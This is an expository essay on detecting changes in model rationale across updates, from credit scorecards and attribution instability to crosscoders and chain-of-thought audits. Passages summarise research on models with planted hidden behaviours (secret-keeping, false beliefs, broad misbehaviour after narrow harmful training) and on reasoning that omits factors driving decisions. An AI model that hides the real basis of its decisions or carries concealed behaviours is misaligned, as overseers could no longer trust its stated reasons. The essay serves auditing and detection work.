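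Operators can estimate churn before an update. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, do so using the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the current one. On chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) finds that one extra model, trained on a resampled copy of the data, is enough to rank cases by how likely they are to flip, and that it ranks them better than the original model's uncertainty about its predictions does.

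To reduce churn, Cormier and colleagues tie the new model to the old one. They replace each training label $y$ with

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model } f \text{ was right about } x \\ \varepsilon y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ lie between 0 and 1. A large $\alpha$ makes the new model imitate the old one where it was right, and a small $\varepsilon$ weakens the pull towards correcting it where it was wrong. The method copies outputs and puts no constraint on the features that produce them. Take scorecards A and B, one of which uses payslips and the other a tick box that matches the payslips in every past record. Tying a new scorecard to A gives the same adjusted labels as tying it to B, so it may still end up using the box.

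### When churn is zero

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that, given any yes-or-no classifier, one can construct another that assigns the same label as the first to every possible input, but whose score has almost any chosen gradient except very close to the decision boundary. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly, and many attribution methods for neural networks use it.

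The construction starts with an unrelated function and shifts it up where the old classifier approves and down where it refuses. For the lender, the unrelated function could be a tenth of the employment points. The new score is that amount plus 12 for applicants the old scorecard approves and plus 2 for the rest, with the cut-off still at 10. An approved January applicant with 8 income points and 2 employment points now scores 12.2, and a refused one with 3 and 2 scores 2.2. A small change in income doesn't change either score, so the gradient for income is zero. But raising the refused applicant's income from 3 points to 8 turns the refusal into an approval.

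The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that gradients can mislead than that the decisions have different reasons. If two classifiers agree on every possible input, changing any feature affects both decisions in the same way, even if it changes their scores differently. But a lender can check only the records it has, and A and B have zero churn on all of them.

### Measured differences between retrainings

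Black and colleagues also measured how often gradients differ in practice. For each tabular dataset they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in the random seed, and another 500 that differed by a single training record. They then drew 24 networks and counted how many of the five features with the largest gradients each of the 276 pairs had in common. For reference, they made the same comparison between different people scored by one network.

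| Share of top five features in common | German credit | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants, same network | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Same applicant, different seeds | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Same applicant, one training record different | 0.49 | 0.91 |

On the German data, two networks shared on average 1.35 of the five features. Their explanations for the same applicant were therefore hardly more alike than one network's explanations for two different applicants. The German dataset is small, with 800 records, and at least two of its networks also reached different decisions on 57 per cent of the test cases, compared with 8 per cent for the Taiwanese data. In both datasets, changing the random seed had a larger effect than leaving out a record.

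Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used the same Taiwanese card accounts but trained gradient-boosted trees and computed SHAP values. Their 100 models differed only in the random seed, and the AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. They ranked 79 features in each model by total absolute SHAP value. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. A marker for customers who carried a balance in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

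Lin and Wang summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. W was very high, at 0.9775, but part of this agreement was almost guaranteed. The feature that came last in all 100 models marks customers who were eight months behind in April, and only 2 of the 30,000 accounts had that status. A model can hardly use such a rare feature, so it stays at the bottom whatever the seed. A lender would learn more from the spread of each feature's rank than from one coefficient for the whole list.

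Agreement between retrained models also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares 190 pairs of retrained models of each type on data with 47 features. It measures the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features on either. The overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree-based types and 0.38 for a neural network, so a typical pair of neural networks shared fewer than three of the five features.

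Differences between types of model can be larger still. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of them, the rank correlation between the two models' feature attributions was below 0.5. Disagreement was concentrated in comparisons between different types, such as tree models and linear models. A linear model's attribution for a feature depends on that feature alone, whereas a tree model's can also depend on the values of other features. In one illustration, both types class a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions contribute most to the tree model's prediction and age to the linear model's. Models that give the same labels may still give quite different scores, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences in their confidence.

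Thackshanaramana also argues that if two models of the same type make the same predictions, their attributions converge as the data grow. This fails when features duplicate each other. A tree that splits once on the payslip and a tree that splits once on the tick box agree on any number of past records, but their interventional Shapley values never get closer.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain how correlated features lead to such differences in gradient-boosted trees. Each new tree fits the error that the earlier trees left. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use removes most of the error that the other could have removed, and later trees have little reason to use the other. In their idealised model, the ratio between the two attributions is

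$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. At 0.8, the feature that came first gets almost 2.8 times as much credit as its twin, and another seed can reverse their positions. They give the example of income and the ratio of debt to income, which can each come out as the main driver in about half of 20 retrainings. In a random forest, the trees don't build on one another and the ratio approaches 1 as their number grows. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

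They conclude that no ranking can match every model, stay the same across retrainings and order all the features at once. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt, a fixed order is wrong about one of them. This limits claims about a whole family of models, but a lender uses one model at a time. If the order of income and debt reverses after an update, and the software computed both sets of attributions correctly, then the reasons behind the lender's decisions have changed.

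### Old explanations tested on new models

Retraining alone can change how a model weighs features, which makes it hard to interpret experiments that also change the data. In a small pilot on a benchmark credit dataset, researchers altered the applicants' profiles, the relation between those profiles and creditworthiness, and the amount of noise. They retrained a random forest on the altered records and compared it with the original on the same unseen applicants. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the most important features and their weights changed considerably. A lender would want some of this change, because a model should weigh features differently once their relation to repayment has changed. Researchers would also have to retrain the forest on the original records with a new seed to find out how much of the change came from the altered data.

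Ozechi measured the difference for card fraud using an isolation forest, which separates records with random splits and treats those that need few splits as anomalies. Ozechi trained the original forest on the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions. For transactions in each of the four later periods, Ozechi replaced the original forest's top five features with medians, as in the faithfulness test, but measured the change in a retrained forest's score. The table compares this change with the changes from replacing the retrained forest's own top five features and from replacing five randomly chosen features.

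| Later period | Retrained forest's top five | Original forest's top five | Five random features | Original as share of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 72% |

The old explanations fell short by 23 to 28 per cent but did about 14 to 16 times as well as chance. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update.

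The gap did not grow from the first period to the last, although one would expect a gap caused by drift to widen as the training data moved further from the original. An isolation forest splits at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also have somewhat different top fives. This alone might account for much of the gap, but Ozechi did not test it. Ozechi also describes the retraining inconsistently. In the methods, each new forest is trained on one period only, but the results for this test refer to all the data up to that period.

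The isolation forest, the model that Ozechi explained, also performed worse over time, although a separate supervised classifier showed no significant drop. The original forest's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the fourth. Its explanations became about 9 per cent less faithful over the same time, and Ozechi acknowledges that detection and fidelity "degrade together". An operator who charted F1 would have noticed a problem.

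### A procedure for comparing two versions

These experiments suggest that a lender could check an update by setting aside reference cases and having both versions score them, so that any difference comes from the models and not the applicants. Past applications may contain no case in which payslip and tick box disagree, so the lender should add some. It can also look separately at the cases on which the versions agree. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) does this for language models, comparing explanations only between versions of similar accuracy and only on texts that all of them label the same way.

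The second requirement is the same baseline and the same attribution software for both versions. Even for one fixed model, SHAP values can vary with the records that the software draws as its baseline and with its own random seed, which is the subject of *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). With these fixed, the lender can measure the distance between versions $f$ and $g$ over $n$ reference cases as

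$$D(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\bigl|S_j^{f}(x) - S_j^{g}(x)\bigr|$$

The distance between the June scorecard and the July one, which drops income, is 4 points per applicant, using June's applicants and January's baseline. All of it comes from income. If the two versions score on different scales, the lender has to convert them to a common scale before measuring the distance.

A hand-written scorecard has no random element, so a distance of 4 is a real change. For a trained model, the lender needs to know what distance to expect by chance. It can retrain the old version on the old data with new seeds until it has, say, 19 models, then add the new version and compute each model's average distance from the other 19. If the new version were another retraining, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the furthest from the rest. Two or three retrainings are too few for this test to mean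 much, though one is enough to rank the cases likely to flip.

What counts as ordinary variation depends on what the lender lets vary. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on breast cancer data for each of ten ways of splitting it. When the regularisation strength, a setting that limits the size of the coefficients, varied between 0.01 and 100, the attributions fell into two clusters at an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. When the strength was fixed, they formed one cluster, which was inevitable because the training method has no random element. Bensmail also reports that runs with similar strengths landed in different clusters. This is puzzling because the coefficients of such a model change smoothly with the strength, and something else may have varied between runs. In any case, a lender that changes the seed, the settings and the type of model in one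 update can't tell which of them shifted the attributions, so it should change one at a time.

An insider who can choose the seed could also train 100 models and submit the one that relies most on an unverified feature, and it would pass as an ordinary retraining. Having someone else pick the seed in advance would prevent this.

The last step is to change one feature at a time and compare how the two versions respond. The lender refused 40 applicants in June, each with 2 income points and 3 employment points. The June and July scorecards both refuse all of them.

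| Change to the 40 refused applicants | Approved by June scorecard | Approved by July scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Income raised from 2 to 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Employment raised from 3 to 8 | 40 | 40 |

The two scorecards made the same decision on every original application (zero churn), but changing one feature is enough to tell them apart. The test doesn't use attributions, so it can also be used to check them. It can miss features that substitute for each other. If a scorecard approves anyone with either a payslip or a tick, removing only one from an applicant who has both won't change the decision. The lender would have to remove both together, or start with applicants who have neither and add one.

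### When correlated features stand in for each other

Much of this variation is arguably harmless. The Taiwanese accounts include six monthly bills and six monthly payments for each customer, and neighbouring months are often similar. If one version relies on September's bill and the next on August's, the bank has verified both, the customer can't easily change either, and almost the same people get credit. A monitor that raised an alarm each time would mostly waste the staff's time. For features like these, a lender can add up the attributions of the group and compare the sums between versions. Caraker and colleagues take a similar approach, averaging attributions across many models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

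The reply holds as long as the features stay correlated and nobody gains by separating them. The payslip and the tick box fail the second condition, because an applicant with no job can gain by ticking the box. Suppose the scorecard is $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$, where $x_1$ is the payslip and $x_2$ the box, with a cut-off of 0.5. This applicant scores $1-w$, so the lender refuses the loan when $w = 0.6$ and approves it when $w = 0.4$. Retraining that moves $w$ from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore allows the fraud to succeed, even though it changes no past decision.

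Correlations can also break down without fraud. Income and the ratio of debt to income may stop moving together in a recession, when people borrow to cover lost wages, and two versions that agreed on every earlier applicant will then make different decisions. Which of the two features a model uses also matters if one is a closer proxy for race or sex than the other, or if the lender tells refused applicants which one to improve.

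Averaging several models makes the rationale steadier. Black and colleagues had a group of networks vote and abstain unless the majority was statistically significant. With ten networks, at least nine must agree. They found no conflicting decisions between such groups, but the groups abstained on 29 per cent of the German cases and 4 per cent of the Taiwanese ones. The attributions agreed better as the groups grew. Caraker and colleagues advise averaging at least 25 models. Shapley values add up across models, so if the lender makes its decisions with the average score, the average attributions describe exactly the model it uses. If it uses only one of the 25, the average attributions may not describe that model or any of the others.

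But averaging the models still lets the box affect the score. If half of the models use the payslip and half use the box, an applicant who falsely ticks the box scores 0.5, exactly the cut-off. The lender would do better to leave the box out, or to verify it and train on records in which the payslip and the box disagree.

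## Comparing the internals and stated reasons of neural networks

Income and employment have their own columns in the lender's records, so the lender can compare their attributions from one month to the next. Suppose the lender also starts to accept letters from applicants, which a language model reads before it returns "approve" or "refuse". A letter has no columns, but the model splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), and software can compute an attribution for each one. The fortieth token of one letter is unrelated to the fortieth token of another, so averaging attributions by position across letters is meaningless.

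Averaging by word is not much better. One applicant writes "nine years with one employer" and another writes "at the council since 2017", which is the same kind of claim with no words in common. The attributions may therefore shift because applicants phrase things differently, even if what the model relies on hasn't changed. A word's effect also depends on the words around it. For example, "missed" counts against an applicant who has missed a payment but in favour of one who has never missed a payment.

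Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because there is no average word to put in place of a real one. If the software deletes a word or substitutes a filler, the model scores text that no applicant would write. Images raise the same problems with pixels, and some properties of an image, such as the blurred background that Adebayo and colleagues planted, do not belong to any particular pixel.

One alternative is to compare the numbers inside the network. Another is to read the reasons that a language model gives for its answer.

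### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. A lender could track each neuron's activation, but these are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a particular combination of neurons, called a direction, for each concept.

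A network with two neurons might represent three concepts, with income as the direction (1, 0), employment as (0, 1) and self-employment as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both income and self-employment. The activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean either income at strength 0.6 and employment at strength 0.8, or self-employment alone at strength 1.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that looks for the simpler reading. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe the standard form. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $h$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

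$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}h$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one entry in a dictionary of concepts, and the matching number in $h$ is how active that entry is. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the numbers in $h$, so it favours explanations that use few entries. In the example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for income plus employment and 1 for self-employment, so the autoencoder would use self-employment.

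The entries come without names. To label an entry, another AI model reads the texts on which that entry is most active and proposes a description. A researcher can also steer the network by raising or lowering an entry's activity while the network runs, and watch how the output changes. Tatsat and Shater used a dictionary of 16,384 entries for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and found that entry 471 concerned credit risk.

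### One dictionary for two versions

If a lender trained a separate dictionary on each version of its model, it would have to work out which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by training one dictionary on the activations of both versions as they read the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare Gemma 2 2B with the version that Google had fine-tuned for conversation. For a text $x$, entry $j$ has a single level of activity $f_j(x)$ but two directions, one for each model:

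$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

An entry that helps to rebuild both models' activations needs a direction of substantial length in each. If only the chat model uses it, the base direction can shrink to nothing. The relative length is therefore a guide to what fine-tuning added:

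$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues classify an entry as chat-only if the result is at least 0.9, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as base-only if it is at most 0.1. The chat-only entries are the candidate changes.

Many of these candidates were false. The original crosscoder penalises each entry by its activity times the combined length of its two directions, and Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty produces false candidates.

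They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty is 1 per unit of strength. For a concept of strength $a$, the crosscoder sets $u$ to minimise $(a-u)^2 + u$, which gives $a - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The result is 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the entry looks chat-only even though the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

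In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into two entries. It can represent the concept correctly, with one entry that has equal directions in both models, or incorrectly, with a chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are always active together. The total length of the directions is the same either way, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favour the correct version.

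To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues take the entry's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best accounts for the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \bigl\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr\|^2$$

Minder and colleagues do the same for the chat model, then divide the base model's result by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.4/1.5 and 2/1.5, so the ratio is 0.2, the true relative strength. To check whether shrinkage made the entry look chat-specific, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. The crosscoder missed 0.4 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.8. They accept an entry as truly chat-specific only if this second ratio is below 0.2, so they would reject this entry.

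The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only entries in the Gemma comparison, and most of them had one or both problems. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active entries in each batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize length, and it discourages splitting a concept because that would take up two of the limited places instead of one. Both crosscoders averaged 100 active entries, but the second had almost no false candidates. Its chat-only entries included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

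A lender that simply counted new entries after an update could therefore be counting artefacts of its own software. Even with the better rule, it would need to know how many entries appear new after an update that changes nothing important. Fine-tuning the old version again with a different random seed would provide this baseline, as retraining does for a tabular model.

### Searching for changes that researchers planted

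The Gemma comparison can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody has a complete list of what fine-tuning for conversation changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that researchers had each changed in a known way. Some had learned false facts from invented documents. One gave hints about a secret word while keeping it hidden. Others had been trained on narrowly harmful data and then misbehaved more widely, as can happen after training on risky financial advice. Another had acquired a preference from training only on sequences of numbers, so reading its training data would not have shown what it had learned.

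Changes like these are hard for an ordinary crosscoder to find, even with BatchTopK. They affect few texts and move the activations only slightly, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and concepts that both versions share take up the limited number of active places. Kassem and colleagues add a term for the difference itself. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned version, the term is

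$$L_\Delta = \bigl\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\bigr\|^2$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ hold the two sets of directions. The method reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared concepts, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the activity of the other 80 per cent, so the shared concepts can't be used to represent the difference. To make small changes easier to see, Kassem and colleagues also drew 200,000 general prompts and had each version answer half of them. They then ran both versions on all the prompts and answers, including answers whose wording fine-tuning had affected.

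From each dictionary, the researchers took the three non-shared entries whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned version relative to the original. They added each direction to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model answered neutral questions such as "What is on your mind?". An entry passed if this brought out or suppressed the planted behaviour. In every setting, the method found entries that passed, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. A simpler technique that uses the difference in activations without a dictionary did equally well, though it relies on an AI agent to probe the model.

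This is good evidence that comparing internals can find a change that is hard to see in the training data, but it is less clear how well this would work for a lender. Kassem and colleagues knew what they had planted and could recognise it in a steered answer. By default they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training texts, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. A lender that receives an update from a supplier may not have that data or know what to look for.

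If the lender changes supplier, the two models may not have the same structure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to such pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It trains the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, aligned token by token because the models split text differently.

### A proposal from Barclays researchers

Tatsat and Shater propose that financial firms monitor the activity of chosen dictionary entries in language models and act when it crosses a threshold. Both work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, but the views in their paper are their own.

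In one illustration, they wrote sentences that express bias in lending and listed the entries that responded strongly. They then scored each new loan text by the share of its active entries that were on the list. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" scored 0.41, and the system flagged it for review. A sentence about income and debt-to-income ratio scored 0.25 and passed. The paper shows five sentences, of which the three flagged ones scored at least 0.36 and the other two at most 0.28. Five sentences are too few to set a threshold or to estimate how many false alarms it would cause.

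In another example, the system checks whether finance entries are active when a model answers a question about finance. If two chosen entries make up less than 20 per cent of all activity, the system looks up official documents before answering. Tatsat and Shater chose the 20 per cent threshold for illustration and show the result for one question, about the deadline for a US company filing. The answer with documents was more detailed and cited its source, but the answer without them already included the basic deadline of four business days.

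These checks each examine a single text. To detect a change in the reasons for its decisions, the lender would have to track the entries over time, for instance by charting the share of letters in which entry 471 is active. For a fixed model, however, activity depends only on the text, so the chart would track only the inputs, counting concepts instead of words. It can't show whether those concepts affected the decisions.

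Steering can show that an entry influences a model's output. Tatsat and Shater asked Gemma-2B to rate financial statements on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and compared its ratings with those of human annotators. When they raised entry 471, the number of very positive statements that the model rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. A lender could calculate an entry's attribution by setting the entry to zero, scoring the letter again and recording the change in the score. Since the entry is the same for every letter, the lender could treat it as a column and feed its attributions into the monitors already used for income.

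In 2025, Tatsat and Shater said such methods were not yet widely known or implemented in real financial systems. According to Bochman's notes in *Beyond the black box* (2026), Tatsat listed several limits in an April 2026 talk: the methods suit open models better than closed commercial ones, an autoencoder may cover only a few layers, and choosing entries and thresholds takes judgement. In October, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) published a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, in which the two researchers discussed their monitoring method.

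### When the chosen entries show nothing

An experiment on financial documents gives a reason for caution about thresholds. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) chooses in advance the 24 entries that respond most to sentences about risk, then adds up their activity at two points as the model reads. At the sentence that states a risk, they were about 60 times as active as in a neutral document when the text was short, and about 30 times when it was long. At the point where the model makes its decision, their total activity looked the same with or without the risk, even at lengths where the risk affected the model's behaviour.

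A lender that watched those entries at the point of decision would conclude that the risk had played no part, but the information must have reached the decision in some other form. It may have been in entries outside the list, or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not capture, since the autoencoder accounted for only 65 to 78 per cent of their variance. Finding no activity is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a response to steering.

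There is also disagreement about how far to trust the dictionaries. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an Astral Codex Ten survey for general readers, reports complaints that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that entries with precise labels often responded to much vaguer material. If two dictionaries for one unchanged model can differ, a lender should train its dictionary more than once before attributing a difference to the update.

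Others doubt that dictionaries are necessary. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds a single main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but warns against comparing the two percentages directly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also quoted by Hindustan Times, doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture.

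If Cammarata is right, two versions of a model could be easier to compare, because fine-tuning usually leaves the neurons in place and a lender could compare them one by one. Nanda's objection would still apply. A neuron with a clear main meaning may affect a decision differently when other neurons are also active.

### Reasons that a language model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought. A lender could store these passages and watch for changes in them without access to the model's internals. But the model produces the passage word by word, just as it produces the decision, and nothing in that process ensures that the passage includes everything the decision depends on.

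*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Models decide whether to interview a job candidate based on a résumé and job description, whether to approve each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications with financial and demographic details, and whether to admit applicants to university. A factor counts as an unmentioned bias only if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Ability in Spanish, for example, had a significant effect on at least one model's hiring decisions, but it didn't count because the model mentioned it. Other factors in the hiring task met both criteria, so a recruiter who read every chain of thought would not have learned that they mattered.

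The test of significance in this study is McNemar's, which compares paired yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the lender prepares 1,000 applications in two forms that differ only in whether the applicant is married. If marriage turns 60 refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

Chance would produce a value that large about twice in 1,000 tries. If marriage instead changed 60 decisions in each direction, the statistic would be 0 and the approval rate would stay the same, even though marital status had decided 120 cases. An auditor should therefore count all the reversals as well as the net effect. Because a language model can give different answers to the same text, the auditor also needs to know how many decisions reverse when the model processes the same application twice.

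Even if the model's explanations sometimes name the factor that mattered, a steady rate of mentions can hide a change in how often that factor affects decisions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions depend on an applicant's claims about employment, and the explanations mention those claims in 80 per cent of those cases. After an update, 200 of 1,000 decisions depend on the claims, but the explanations mention them in only 40 per cent of those cases. The lender finds 80 such explanations both times. It needs an independent measure of how many decisions depended on the claims to tell that the model now relies on them more often and mentions them less reliably.

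A stated reason may also be true but too vague to help. A version that relies on payslips and one that relies on the tick box may both write "the applicant has a full-time job", so the lender can't tell from the reason whether the decision depended on the payslips or the tick box. The wording can also stay the same because the lender fine-tuned each version on the same sample explanations, even if the decisions now depend on something else.

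A change in a model's stated reasons is somewhat more informative than a change in its internals, but a new version may just have a different writing style. In either case, the lender can test the two versions as it would two scorecards, by altering one claim in each letter and comparing how many decisions reverse. This test needs only the models' decisions, so it also works for closed models.

Editing letters tests only the claims that someone thinks to change. For an open model, a crosscoder can help find more claims to test. If it has an entry that only the new version uses, that entry points to a concept the lender can add to some letters and remove from others.

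## Security experiments on poisoned and evaded classifiers

An applicant who invents a career needs one wrong decision, and a criminal who wants malicious network traffic to pass as harmless needs perhaps a few hundred. Neither cares about the classifier's other decisions. A defender who monitors only approval and error rates can miss both, because a few hundred wrong decisions can change a rate by less than random variation does.

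### A hundred frauds among 200,000 applications

Suppose a lender receives 200,000 applications a month and approves 60 per cent of them. A fraud ring wins approval for 100 applications that the lender would have refused if they had been truthful. The approval rate rises by 100/200,000, or 0.05 percentage points. But the rate also varies by chance. If each application has a 60 per cent chance of approval, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is

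$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200{,}000}} \approx 0.0011$$

or 0.11 percentage points, so the fraud moves the rate by less than half of one standard deviation. If the lender sets an alarm at three standard deviations, the ring can win about 660 extra approvals in a month before the alarm has even a one in two chance of going off. Real rates vary more than this, because seasons and advertising change who applies, and the ring then has more room still.

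The error rate is no better at revealing the fraud. If all 100 borrowers default, they add 0.05 percentage points to an error rate of 16 per cent, less than its standard deviation of 0.08 points. The defaults also take a year or more to appear, and the ring can repeat the fraud every month until then.

Average attributions have the same weakness. Suppose $m$ of $n$ applicants are frauds, and each fraud's attribution for some feature lies $k$ standard deviations from the average. The average then moves by $km/n$ standard deviations, while chance moves it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of the two is

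$$z = \frac{km}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If employment attributions average zero with a standard deviation of 2.4, and each invented career has an attribution of +6, then $k$ is 2.5 and $z$ is 0.56. The approval rate follows the same formula with $k$ at about 2, which gives a $z$ of 0.46. Attributions are only slightly more sensitive than the approval rate here, and neither change would be noticeable. At a lender with four times as many applicants, it would take twice as many frauds to produce the same $z$.

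The same 100 cases are easier to detect within a small group. Suppose about 25 applicants in an ordinary month combine a very low income with a very long stated career. If they apply independently, that number has a standard deviation of about 5, so 100 more would be a rise of 20 standard deviations. A lender that clusters its explanations doesn't have to specify the group in advance, but it does have to allow for the number of groups it checks. Among a thousand groups, at least one will often be three standard deviations from its usual size by chance. A rise of 20 would still exceed any sensible threshold.

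### Why applicants change the cheap features

People who are not criminals also adjust to whatever a classifier rewards. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that gives each person $x$ either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the classifier and may change $x$ into $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$, choosing

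$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \bigl(f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr)$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person makes a change only if some acceptable $y$ costs less than 2. Jury wants decisions that are right about the original $x$. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school learns that the number of books at home predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

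For the lender in the running example, suppose that a point of income costs 1 to fake, because the applicant needs forged payslips, and a point of employment costs 0.1. A refused January applicant, with 3 income points and 2 employment points, is 5 points short of the cut-off. Faking income would cost 5, which is more than the loan is worth to the applicant. Faking employment would cost 0.5. In general, if a scorecard gives feature $j$ a weight of $a_j$ and one unit of that feature costs $c_j$ to fake, the most that a person can add to the score with a budget of $B$ is

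$$B \,\max_j \frac{a_j}{c_j}$$

because the feature with the highest ratio always gives the most points for the money. The lender's exposure therefore depends on how heavily the scorecard relies on the features that are cheapest to fake.

An attribution monitor can show that people have started to exploit this exposure, but it doesn't measure the exposure. In January, employment attributions were zero for everyone, yet all 40 refused applicants could have won approval by lying about their employment. The lender can measure the exposure in advance by raising the features that are easy to fake on old applications and rescoring them, as it would to compare two scorecards.

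The July scorecard is more exposed to false claims about employment, although it approves the same 60 of June's applicants as the June scorecard. If the form allows at most 8 points for employment, the June scorecard refuses anyone with no income points, whatever career they claim. The July scorecard ignores income and approves the same person.

Whoever sets the classifier can respond to gaming by making acceptance harder. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), a cut-off of 50 is perfectly accurate if nobody games the classifier, and 52 is perfectly accurate if people do. The higher cut-off works because everyone who deserves to pass can reach 52 and nobody else can. But deserving people who score 50 or 51 must now make a change that they did not need before. In lending, where that change may be a lie, a higher cut-off would reject the deserving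 applicants with those scores who report honestly.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs have the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

This case is easy because Jury only has to choose one threshold well. Let $t$ be the lowest value of $c_2(y)$ among the $y$ that Jury accepts. If staying put costs nothing, a person passes after gaming exactly when $c_1(x)$ is greater than $t - 2$, however complicated the classifier is. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

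They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can change some features easily, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier (a support vector machine), even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

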